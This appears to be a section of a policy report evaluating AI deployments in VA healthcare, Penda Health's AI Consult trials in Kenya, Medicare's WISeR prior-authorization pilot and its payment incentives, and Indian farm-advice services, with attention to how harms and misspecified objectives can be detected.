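Tagging is harder with general-purpose chatbots than with a dedicated tool. An AI scribe can add a tag automatically when it sends a draft to the record, but text that a clinician copies from a chat window has no tag. VA could ask clinicians to tick a box, which they would sometimes forget when busy, or connect the chatbots to the record system, which would take time and money.

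### The recommendations and progress since

VA guidance warned in July 2023 that generative AI could seriously harm veterans' privacy and safety. Two and a half years later, VA OIG's preliminary warning, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that VA's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve such risks. The AI leaders had not coordinated with the National Center for Patient Safety when they introduced the chatbots for clinical use. In 2025 the center had tried to get AI added to the causes that staff can select in a safety report, but the Defense Health Agency, which shares the reporting system, made no formal decision.

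The June report recommended that VA define which clinical uses of the chatbots it allows and who oversees them, evaluate whether to apply the scribe's safeguards to the chatbots, and cover AI risks in its patient-safety programmes, with training for staff on recognizing and reporting problems. VA agreed to the first recommendation in principle and to the other two outright, and set April 2027 as the target date for all three.

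After the January warning, VA gave the patient-safety center a seat on a committee that assesses AI, and the center planned to add an AI category to the next version of the reporting system. The promised guidance will also include penalties for inappropriate use of the chatbots, which could discourage clinicians from mentioning the chatbots in incident reports. The inspectors cite guidance that calls for voluntary, blinded reporting of AI-related incidents. The Joint Commission, which accredits VA's hospitals, co-wrote that guidance.

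The inspector general's website listed all three recommendations as open when the report came out. VA's senior staff have since changed. Bureaucracy Times reports that the under secretary who signed VA's response resigned in July and the chief technology and AI officer had announced his departure in March. FedScoop reports that an acting head had taken over the health service, and GovCIO Media's *VA Moves AI Beyond Pilots to Improve Veteran Care* quotes an acting chief AI officer.

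VA is expanding its AI scribe, according to *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* (Robles, 2026). Clinicians can rate or comment on each note the scribe drafts, and Becker's Hospital Review reports that the supplier and VA's contract team use this feedback. This feedback misses any errors that clinicians overlook, but it still gives VA more information about the scribe than it has about the chatbots.

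### How Penda's alerts reach clinicians

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks the officer's work during the visit. Each time the officer fills in an important field, such as the diagnosis or medication, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, without the patient's name or other identifiers. It also sends a summary of relevant clinical guidelines and a description of Penda's clinics.

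The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, usually within three seconds. A green tick means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer can open or leave. Red means a safety-critical issue and triggers a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer can then change the entry, which reruns the check, or leave it as it is. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had led her to listen to an infant's chest, where she heard signs of a heart defect that a specialist later confirmed.

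Until 2025, officers had to press a button to ask for advice. Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases from this earlier version and found no harmful advice. But in a larger review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), most often an inappropriate medication. Some mistakes came from local shorthand, as when the model expanded "FGC" in one note to "female genital circumcision" although the officer had meant "fair general condition".

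Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, the probability of finding none in 100 cases would be about 0.03%. Even for just the 2.5% that raised major concerns, it would be about 8%. The two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards, and the cases came from different periods. A health service that relied only on its own small audit could have concluded that the tool was harmless.

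Officers carried the harmful advice into their final notes, in full or in part, in 67 of the 115 cases. This is overreliance if the officers could have recognized the mistakes. The tool also helped them reduce or remove risks in 118 cases. Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice. The case is not evidence of misalignment, because the model made ordinary errors while performing its intended task.

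### The comparison of clinicians with and without AI Consult

When Penda introduced the automatic version in January 2025, it gave access to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each clinic. For the rest, it ran the tool in "shadow mode", which generated and logged alerts but did not display them. Penda could therefore see how often officers without access made choices that triggered an alert.

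*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports on 39,849 visits at 15 clinics over 11 weeks, although the two groups in its analysis add up to 39,579. The researchers drew a random sample of 5,666 visits and asked 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate the notes. The physicians, who did not know that the study involved an AI tool, scored history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

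The table gives the results for the main period, which began in March. The first two columns of percentages follow from the last two columns.

| Type of error | Error rate without AI Consult | Error rate with AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) | 11 |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) | 28 |
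| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) | 18 |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7–18%) | 14 |

The tool improved the ratings, but physicians still found fault with about half of the treatments in the group that had it. The median visit was also longer with the tool, at 16 minutes compared with 13 without it.

One weakness of the ratings is that physicians often disagreed. Their agreement on whether a visit contained an error was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This makes individual ratings unreliable, though it would tend to make a difference between the groups harder to detect rather than create one.

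Second, the raters saw only the written notes. AI Consult prompted officers to write more, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. This may partly explain why the largest improvement was in history-taking. Two OpenAI models that rated the same kinds of notes found larger falls in treatment errors than the physicians did, at 19% and 22%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this could be an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Officers had been revising their notes until one language model stopped flagging problems, so other language models might also rate those notes highly.

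### What happened when clinicians ignored alerts

Penda tracked how often a visit ended with a red alert still unresolved. In the first weeks, this "left in red" rate was 35–40% whether or not officers were shown the alerts. Penda judged that the alerts were mostly good and that officers were not acting on them. It fixed technical delays, sent experienced colleagues to coach officers, and told each officer how their rate compared with their peers'. The rate then fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

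Treatment errors followed a similar pattern. They were 4% lower with the tool in the first month, a difference that could be due to chance, and 13% lower in the main period. Because officers were ranked by their left-in-red rate, they could improve their score by writing whatever turned the alert green. The physicians' ratings provided a check on this, with errors in 68% of treatments left in red, 54% of those left in yellow and 34% of those left in green. The colours were therefore informative for treatments, but green did not guarantee that a treatment was free of errors. For tests, the colour had no clear relationship to errors.

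Ignored or unseen alerts may have contributed to serious harm. Staff filed 12 patient-safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients whose officers had the tool. In three of those seven, following the alerts would probably have prevented or reduced the harm. One concerned an infant who died after arriving with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult had produced several red alerts that recommended giving oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the officer saw them, because the death happened early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always appear and Penda was not yet recording whether officers acknowledged them.

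A young adult with chest pain also died after seeing an officer in the comparison group. The tool had raised red alerts, but it was running in shadow mode, so the officer could not see them. An ethics committee had approved the study, and nobody yet knew whether the tool helped patients. But a health service that uses shadow mode should decide in advance whether anyone will watch the hidden alerts for emergencies.

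In three other reports, AI Consult failed to suggest a safer option, for example when an officer prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. Korom and colleagues found no report in which the tool's advice had created a new danger, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If about half of the visits contained a treatment error, as the ratings suggest, there were roughly 20,000 errors during the study, and staff filed 12 reports. Many of the errors were probably too minor to report, but the gap shows how little voluntary reporting can reveal, even at an organization that is looking for problems. VA relied on the same kind of system.

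### The later trial with patient outcomes

The first study found no clear effect on patients. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose officers had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a second trial designed to settle the question. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025 and again randomly assigned officers to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

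Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The adjustment mattered because the groups were uneven. For example, one clinic accounted for 23% of patients in the AI group and 9% in the other. In absolute terms, the result is compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

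The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could not have detected a small benefit. It was also too small to rule out rare harms. Six patients died and 27 went to hospital, but reviewers linked none of these events to the tool. Later simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

The effect may have been weak because officers still ignored much of the advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officers' decisions were unjustified in 716 cases. This looks like widespread underreliance. Unlike the earlier study, the trial offered officers no extra incentives to use the tool.

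Another possible reason is that most of the errors physicians see in the notes do not affect patients within two weeks. In the first study, about half of treatments contained an error by the raters' standard, yet in the trial treatment failed for only one patient in 50. Many common infections clear up whatever the officer prescribes, and some of the harm from a bad decision, such as missing a case of high blood pressure, takes years to appear. Both the first study and the trial found that the tool improved the quality of care as physicians judge it from notes, but nobody has shown that it makes patients healthier.

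### OpenAI's part in the research

OpenAI funded the first study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Several of its employees are co-authors, as are members of the Penda team that built the tool. Both organizations stood to gain from a good result. Random assignment and blinded ratings reduce the opportunity for bias, but the authors still chose what to measure and emphasize.

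The later trial was more independent than the first study. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and OpenAI had no role in its design, analysis or publication, though OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice during AI Consult's development. Two of its authors hold stock options in Penda. The trial's headline result was less favorable, but this is weak evidence of bias in the first study, because the two studies measured different things and both found that the notes improved.

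### The two deployments on the five tests

| Test | VA's chatbots | Penda's AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing a failure to the AI | Not possible from the patient's record | Possible from logs of the notes, the alert and the final entry |
| Right answer from an independent source | None | Physicians' ratings and patient outcomes, each with limits |
| Exposure | Unknown | Known for every visit in the studies |
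| Records survive | Notes survive, but without any sign of AI's role | First study's data kept for five years after publication, then destroyed |
| Outside access | Inspector general could examine VA's files and interview leaders | Outside researchers ran the later trial and plan to release data |

Outside access is the only criterion on which VA does well. VA's inspector general has legal powers that no researcher at Penda had, and published its findings within eight months of opening the review. But the inspectors could establish only that the safeguards were missing, because there were no records to show whether any veteran had been harmed. The VA case therefore can't be classed as misalignment, overreliance or harmful failure, although it could include any or all of them.

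Penda had advantages that a large public health service would struggle to match. It employed only about 100 clinical officers, used a single record system that its supplier was willing to modify, and had outside research funding. But much of the evidence came from features that don't depend on a trial. Penda built AI Consult into the patient record, so the software could log each alert with the note that prompted it and the officer's final decision. The model itself cost about four US cents per patient.

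Agweyu and colleagues have promised to publish anonymized records from 2,000 Penda visits within a year of the trial's publication, including the officer's notes, the model's advice and the patient's outcome. Outsiders could then run a newer model on those notes to see whether it repeats the old model's mistakes.

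## AI review of treatment requests in US Medicare

Since January 2026, private companies using AI have reviewed requests for certain treatments in six US states under Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and some disabled Americans. Doctors who go ahead after a refusal may not be paid for the treatment. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, calls this pilot the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. CMS pays the companies a share of the spending that their denials avert.

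Private insurers often require doctors to get approval before treating a patient, a practice called prior authorization, but traditional Medicare has rarely done so. WISeR applies prior authorization to 13 services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. It operates in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with one contractor covering each state. About 207,500 people in those states received at least one of these services in 2024, according to *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) by KFF, a health-policy research organization.

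The contractor's software and clinicians check each request against Medicare's existing coverage rules, and the contractor should normally answer within three days. After a denial, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician. A doctor can also treat the patient without submitting a request, but the contractor then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.

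### The payment formula

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets the payment for a denied request at

$$P=B\,(1-d)\,r\,q.$$

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $B$, regional benchmark | Medicare's average spending in the state on visits that included this service, over the previous 12 months | Varies by service and place |
| $d$, discount | Share of 2025 claims for the service in that state that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary | Varies by service and state |
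| $r$, payment rate | The contractor's share | 25% |
| $q$, quality adjustment | Depends on the contractor's accuracy and timeliness | 100%, 95% or 90% |

CMS uses the benchmark to estimate averted spending because there is no bill for a treatment that never happened. If the doctor had already treated the patient, CMS instead uses the amount it would have paid on the denied claim. The discount removes savings that Medicare was making before WISeR.

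Suppose a doctor asks to implant a nerve stimulator and the contractor says no. The guide gives no dollar benchmarks or discounts, so this example borrows KFF's national average of $17,200 for stimulator services in 2024 and assumes a discount of 5%. With the best quality score, the contractor earns

$$\$17{,}200\times0.95\times0.25\times1=\$4{,}085.$$

With the worst score, it earns about $3,677. If it approves the request, it earns nothing and still pays for the review.

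### Where the formula could reward a wrong denial

Nothing in the formula depends directly on whether a particular denial was correct. A contractor keeps its payment for a wrong denial unless someone gets the decision reversed. Let $u$ be the chance of a reversal that cancels the payment, and $k$ the extra cost to the contractor of denying a request instead of approving it, mainly clinicians' time and resubmissions. A wrong denial then makes money on average if

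$$(1-u)P>k.$$

If $k$ is $300, wrongly denying the stimulator is profitable unless doctors overturn more than 93% of such denials. But for a treatment with a benchmark of $1,000, the payment is at most $237.50, and a wrong denial loses money even if nobody challenges it. The $300 is invented, but for any fixed cost, the incentive to deny wrongly is strongest for expensive treatments.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* presents several rules as safeguards. Contractors must pay for processing every resubmission and can earn only one payment per patient for a given service, which gives them a reason to get the first decision right. They lose the payment if a resubmission or appeal succeeds. CMS also audits their decisions and can withhold payment or remove a contractor from the programme.

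These rules work best when the doctor persists, because the contractor keeps its payment if the patient gives up. An appeal is possible only after the treatment has been provided and billed, so the doctor or patient has to risk not being paid. Under the guide, a successful resubmission cancels the contractor's payment only if it arrives within 120 days of the first decision. As written, this rule could let a contractor keep its payment when a discouraged doctor reapplies successfully after five months, even though Medicare has saved nothing.

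Contractors may also deny a request because of technical errors or missing documents. This can earn them as much as denying a useless operation, if the request contains the few details needed to calculate the payment. If a patient who is refused an injection later needs surgery, the formula does not subtract the cost of the surgery.

The quality adjustment is too small to offset much of this. A contractor that falls from the top band to the bottom loses 10% of its payments, which it could recover by issuing 11% more denials that stand. A score of 59% also leads to the same cut as a score of 5%. CMS's power to expel a contractor is a stronger deterrent, but it depends on auditors finding the incorrect denials.

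There is a reasonable case for paying contractors by results. Medicare pays its regular claims contractors for the cost of their reviews, which gives them little financial reason to look for waste. Some WISeR rules also favour doctors who follow the coverage criteria. Doctors who submit at least ten requests and get at least 90% approved can become exempt from review, and contractors may lower that threshold but not raise it. Contractors earn nothing from approvals, so they save money by exempting reliable doctors.

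Even so, the formula is a misspecified objective. CMS wants Medicare to refuse only care that fails its criteria, but it pays for any refusal that is not overturned. The savings target behind Robodebt was misspecified in a similar way. The incentive is clear from the formula, but showing that a contractor has acted on it requires case data. If the data showed that contractors had wrongly denied care to earn more, WISeR would be a "broad only" case of misalignment. A "narrow" case would require evidence about what the AI itself was pursuing, and very little is public about the contractors' software.

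### Delays in the first months

The most detailed figures on patients come from Washington state, where the contractor is Virtix Health. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report by Democratic senator Maria Cantwell, includes a hospital association's April 2026 survey of 16 hospitals. Times rose from about two weeks to between four and eight weeks, though the report describes these in one place as the wait for approval and in another as the time to complete the procedure. At the University of Washington's hospitals, replies to treatment requests took 15–20 days on average, and almost 100 patients were waiting for spinal injections. Cantwell opposes WISeR and the hospitals have a financial interest in fewer checks, but CMS's own records also describe serious delays.

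The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained those records by suing CMS. EFF reports that one request went unanswered for 83 days. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters from CMS to four of the six contractors that help explain the delay. In February, New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, and CMS learned that Arizona's had sent no decision letters. CMS had told members of Congress that early reports showed decisions taking one to three days. That could be accurate if it excludes the time taken to send the decisions to doctors.

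The contractors blamed a rushed start. CMS announced the programme only about six months before launch. A month before launch, Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, warned that its software was unfinished and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. According to the law firm Parker Poe (2026), CMS required Virtix to produce a corrective plan for missing deadlines, not because its AI was inaccurate.

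Delays are poor evidence that the contractors are gaming the formula, because a late answer earns nothing and can lower the quality score. But delays can still be harmful failures. Cantwell's report describes Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman who could not leave the house because of back pain. The contractor denied his injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request. Under the formula, the reversal cancels any payment for the denial.

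### Denials and the clinicians who review them

Approval rates differ widely between states, as the table shows. The figures come from CMS records that EFF released, a Washington Post report cited in Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, slides published by the Ohio State Medical Association (2026), and a statement Oklahoma's contractor made to Think Global Health.

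| State | Contractor | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Virtix | More denials than approvals in the first three months |
| Texas | Cohere Health | 62% approved at first, 84% after physician review |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | About 80% approved |
| Oklahoma | Humata Health | 88% approved immediately |

All these contractors work under the same formula, so the incentive alone cannot explain the differences. They may apply the criteria differently, receive different kinds of requests or count them differently. In Ohio, for example, the contractor dismissed about 22% of cases without a medical review, for reasons such as an ineligible provider.

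Critics compare WISeR with private Medicare plans, which often approve more than 90% of requests, but the comparison is weak because CMS chose the WISeR services on the suspicion that doctors overuse them. There is stronger evidence in a March letter to Virtix, in which CMS mentioned "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following the programme's guidance. But CMS was raising questions rather than reporting a finding, and as Hanson notes, the letters do not establish that anyone lost medically necessary care.

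CMS's main defence is that a licensed clinician must review every denial. This makes wrong denials less likely, and because software can approve a request without that review, the process should tilt errors towards approval. The Texas figures suggest that the review has some effect. Of all requests, 38% were not approved at first, and physicians then approved 58% of those, or 22% of the total. If the AI had recommended denying all of the requests not approved at first, physicians overruled it far more often than Polish job counsellors overruled their profiling system. But the software may only have passed on cases it could not settle, without recommending denial.

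The research on child welfare and benefits offices suggests that reviewers catch more errors when they can check the original records, as WISeR's clinicians can. However, these clinicians work for the company that earns money if a denial stands.

It is unclear how much the AI influences decisions. An engineer at one contractor told Think Global Health anonymously that the AI performs much like the text-analysis software insurers have used for decades, and that CMS employees make the final decisions. But according to CMS's guide, the contractors make those decisions.

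### The likely scale

KFF expects WISeR's first-year impact to be modest. The services it covers accounted for $12.3 billion in 2024, or 5.3% of traditional Medicare's spending on outpatient and doctors' services nationwide. Skin substitutes made up 83% of the $12.3 billion, mostly because their prices had risen sharply. On the day WISeR began, CMS introduced a flat national price for skin substitutes that it expects to cut spending on them by nearly 90%. Based on 2024 figures, that cut would leave about $3 billion in nationwide spending on all the covered services, and only about a fifth of the patients who receive them live in the six WISeR states.

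Thousands of people can face long waits even if the effect on the budget is modest. The price cut also makes WISeR harder to evaluate, because spending in the six states would have fallen sharply even without it. CMS chose the states partly because it could compare them with others under the same regional claims contractors, and a fair estimate of savings will depend on that comparison.

### How researchers proved a similar fault in 2019

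A study of another health algorithm provides an example of proof that an objective was misspecified. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined commercial software that helped hospitals choose patients for extra care. The hospitals wanted to find the people with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient would cost.

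The researchers had the software's scores, insurance costs and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. At the cutoff for automatic enrolment (the top 3% of scores), Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the software had done its stated task of predicting cost. But among equally sick patients, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, partly because they had less access to care. Predicted cost therefore understated Black patients' needs, even though the software did not use race as an input.

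The researchers calculated that replacing healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold would have raised the Black share of those automatically enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the same data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The software's developer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that training the model to predict a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%.

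This is "broad only" misalignment, and the evidence for it is unusually complete. From scores and costs alone, the researchers would have concluded that the software worked. They needed the health records to see that it was predicting the wrong thing, and the retrained models to show that a different target would have helped people the old one missed.

### What WISeR would have to release

| Evidence in the 2019 study | Equivalent for WISeR |
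|---|---|
| The software's score for each patient | The AI's output for each request, its version, and the clinician's decision |
| Cost, which the software predicted | The payment each denial earned, with its benchmark, discount and quality adjustment |
| Health records, which showed need | The medical records behind each request, and independent clinicians' judgement of whether it met Medicare's criteria |
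| Results under a different target | Decisions on the same requests by reviewers whose pay does not depend on the answer |

The independent clinicians should see a random sample of approvals as well as denials, without knowing what the contractor decided. If the contractor wrongly approves and wrongly denies treatments equally often, it may just be careless. If it wrongly denies more often, especially for the treatments it earns most by denying, gaming becomes a more likely explanation. Suppose 25% of 500 denials of expensive treatments were wrong, against 15% of 500 denials of cheap ones. The ten-point gap would have a margin of error of about five points. Expensive treatments may also be harder to judge, which is why the comparison with reviewers on fixed pay matters.

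In a June 2026 letter, a group of House Democrats asked CMS for approval, appeal and reversal rates, waiting times, and the share of denied requests that Medicare eventually paid for (Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene, 2026). They also asked when CMS would release its first audit. The requested figures would show how often the safeguards cancel a payment, but not how many unchallenged denials were wrong.

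CMS has much of the relevant data. Contractors report their decisions every quarter, and CMS holds the claims that would show what treatment patients received later. Under the guide's timetable, CMS could calculate final payments for the first quarter from late July. Patient privacy rules out publishing full medical records, but CMS sets the programme's data-sharing policy and could give researchers controlled access. The Texas contractor referred journalists' questions to CMS because CMS sets that policy.

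### The lawsuit and the votes in Congress

Most of what the public knows so far about the contractors' conduct comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit that EFF filed in March 2026. EFF published about 1,000 pages from CMS in September, and in October Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced more than 800 more in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. EFF says the documents include contracts, status reports, the actuary's estimates and a guide to the audits. It also requested any tests of the AI for accuracy and bias, but says little is known about how the algorithms work or what data the companies trained them on.

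In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the document launching WISeR was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress first. This allowed opponents to seek a fast-track repeal, but on 16 July senators voted 50–46 against taking it up (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress*, 2026). Some Republicans also oppose the programme, and in June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee moved to cut off its funding (Olsen, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*, 2026).

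That bill stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap spending law that left WISeR running. The law expires on 11 December 2026, so opponents will have another chance to block WISeR's funding before Democrats take control of both chambers in January. If WISeR survives, CMS may extend it to more states and services. A planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions, and says some of the new services would need faster decisions.

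## AI services for farmers and automated ration-card checks in India

India's agriculture ministry has put several AI advice services into wide use without measuring whether they leave farmers better off. A farmer who gets bad advice may not know for months that anything went wrong, and has no dated refusal to challenge, as a doctor does when Medicare's contractors turn down a treatment. In a separate programme, the state of Telangana used software to help decide which households could have ration cards, which entitle them to cheap food. Households that the software wrongly excluded dropped out of the official records.

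### What the farm services do and how many people they reach

Kisan e-Mitra is a voice chatbot that answers questions in 11 languages about PM-Kisan, a national income-support scheme for farmers who own land. Farmers can also use it to check whether they qualify and whether a payment has gone out. In February 2026 it was handling about 8,000 queries a day and had answered a total of 9.5 million, according to the Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare's *Outcome of Digital Agriculture Initiatives* (2026). TelecomTalk reports that these came from 5.3 million farmers, an average of fewer than two queries each.

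The published query counts are inconsistent. Apolitical's *Kisan e-Mitra* cites government figures from April 2025 of 20,000 queries a day and more than 9.2 million in total. The Press Information Bureau (2026) reported a December total of more than 9.3 million. That is a rise of at most 200,000 in eight months, or fewer than 1,000 queries a day. The ministry may have changed what it counts, but until it explains the difference, nobody can use these totals to measure exposure.

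Bharat-VISTAAR covers more subjects. According to Tech Observer's *Centre Launches AI-Powered Bharat-VISTAAR Platform for Farmers*, it launched in February 2026 in Hindi and English, with a telephone number for farmers without smartphones. It gives crop advice, weather forecasts and market prices, identifies pests, and answers questions about 18 government schemes. IndiAgri's *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers, but Centre yet to assess impact* (2026) reports that by July it had served 300,000 farmers and handled 7.2 million queries. That is 24 queries per farmer, so the ministry may be counting each turn of a conversation as a query or leaving unregistered callers out of the number of farmers. NITI Aayog, the government's policy institute, titled a page *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture*. The 140 million is more than 450 times the number served, and is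 presumably the number of farmers the service could one day reach.

The AI monsoon forecasts have gone to far more people. In May and June 2025, the ministry sent about 38 million farmers in 13 states text messages predicting, two to four weeks ahead, when the rains would start. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*, a registry entry by a nonprofit that worked on the project, reports that a pilot the year before reached 9.45 million farmers.

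The forecasts are also the only service of these with published accuracy results. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) assesses the two models behind them, Google's NGCM and the European weather centre's AIFS. The 2025 season was a hard test because the rains reached southern India very early and then stalled for more than two weeks. Both models captured this pattern in forecasts started on 20 May, and both improved on a baseline forecast by most of the researchers' measures. These results cover each model separately, not the calibrated probabilities that farmers received. But anyone can check a rain forecast within weeks. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) credits the India Meteorological Department with publishing 125 years of rain-gauge data.

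Evidence that farmers benefited is much weaker. Lokmat Times reports a government statement that 31–52% of surveyed farmers adjusted their sowing and land preparation because of the 2025 forecasts. These figures are self-reported and do not show whether the farmers gained from the changes. Some of the surveys may also have overstated how many farmers used the forecasts. In the state of Odisha, PxD drew 70% of its monitoring sample from farmers who had been more likely to answer and listen to forecast calls in 2024, so a simple average of their answers would be too high.

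| Service | Published reach | Published accuracy | Published effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kisan e-Mitra | 9.5 million queries from 5.3 million farmers | None in the ministry's replies to parliament | None in the ministry's replies to parliament |
| Bharat-VISTAAR | 7.2 million queries from 300,000 farmers | None in the ministry's replies to parliament | None in the ministry's replies to parliament |
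| AI monsoon forecasts | 38 million farmers in 2025 | Both models beat a baseline on most measures | 31–52% of surveyed farmers said they changed their plans |

In February 2026 five members of parliament asked whether the government had assessed the effect of its digital farm services on productivity and income. The minister answered that the ministry "consistently evaluates the outcomes", but for Kisan e-Mitra he gave only the number of queries and languages. The one study he cited was about drones. In July the same minister told the upper house that the government had made no specific assessment of the overall impact of AI in farming.

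Query counts are a poor measure of whether a service works, since they can rise because it is failing. A farmer who gets a useless answer about a missing payment may ask again, which adds to the count. Wadhwani AI, a nonprofit that worked on Kisan e-Mitra, reports 2.69 million queries in 186 days in *Empowering millions of Indian farmers with instant AI chatbot support*, a 668% increase on the old manual process for grievances. That increase doesn't show that more farmers received their payments.

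Auditors could easily check Kisan e-Mitra's answers against the payment scheme's records, which show who is eligible and who has been paid. If they checked 500 randomly chosen answers and found 10% wrong, the margin of error would be less than three percentage points.

### Why bad farm advice is hard to detect

Advice about crops is much harder to check, partly because the harm appears late. In PxD's *Monsoon Forecast Dissemination 2024*, surveyors asked farmers in May and June whether they had used the forecasts, and between August and October what they had decided to do. They collected data on income and consumption only around harvest. A chatbot's developer may have replaced the model by then, so investigators would need a log of what the old version told each farmer.

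Weather and prices also make it hard to tell whether bad advice caused a farmer's loss. In Telangana, a monsoon that arrives three weeks late cuts cotton yields by 5.2–8.6%, according to *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials. If bad advice about spraying reduced a grower's cotton crop by 5%, the loss would look like the effect of a somewhat late monsoon, and a high market price could hide it altogether.

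Farmers often judge a season by looking at their neighbours' fields. This can reveal one farmer's mistake, but if a service gives the whole district the same bad advice, everyone's harvest falls and the cause appears to be a bad year.

Bad advice is unlikely to show up in complaints, because a farmer would have to remember it months later, connect it with a loss and know where to complain. PxD's surveyors could not assume that farmers remembered receiving the forecast, so they asked. A lack of complaints therefore offers little reassurance, as does the absence of AI from VA's patient-safety reports.

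### A trial of monsoon forecasts in 250 villages

A randomized trial can avoid most of these problems, because weather and prices should affect all groups alike. In 2022 economists randomly assigned 250 villages in Telangana to three groups. In 100 villages, 497 households received a monsoon forecast about 40 days before the rains were due. Another 248 households, in 50 villages, received insurance. The 495 study households in the remaining 100 villages received neither. The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and was not one of the AI forecasts that the ministry sent in 2025.

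The researchers asked farmers when they expected the rains before telling them the forecast, which was for an average year. It was therefore bad news for farmers who had expected an early monsoon and good news for those who had expected a late one. After receiving the forecast, farmers' expectations were 27% closer to the forecast date than those of farmers in the comparison villages. The table shows how their behaviour changed.

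| Outcome | Forecast was worse than expected | Forecast was better than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Land cultivated | 22% less | 21% more |
| Crop choice | 31% less likely to add a crop | 36% more likely to grow a cash crop |
| Running a non-farm business | 42% more | 35% less |
| Farm profit, excluding flooded farms | $341 lower | $493 higher |

The changes in land use nearly cancel out. Evaluators who looked only at the average change in cultivated land could have concluded that farmers ignored the forecast, when many had acted on it. To avoid this mistake with its own messages, the ministry would need to know what farmers expected before receiving them.

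The profit figures are imprecise, and they exclude flooded farms because, after severe floods, earnings no longer depended on what farmers had planted. The effect on living standards was clearer. Households that received the forecast consumed 7% more food per person than those in the comparison villages.

The forecast was extremely accurate that year, so the trial measured the value of an accurate forecast. Tests on the past 50 years suggest that the Potsdam forecast is right about 73% of the time. Farmers act on forecasts, so a wrong one would lead some to plant too much and others too little. The trial could not show how much they would lose.

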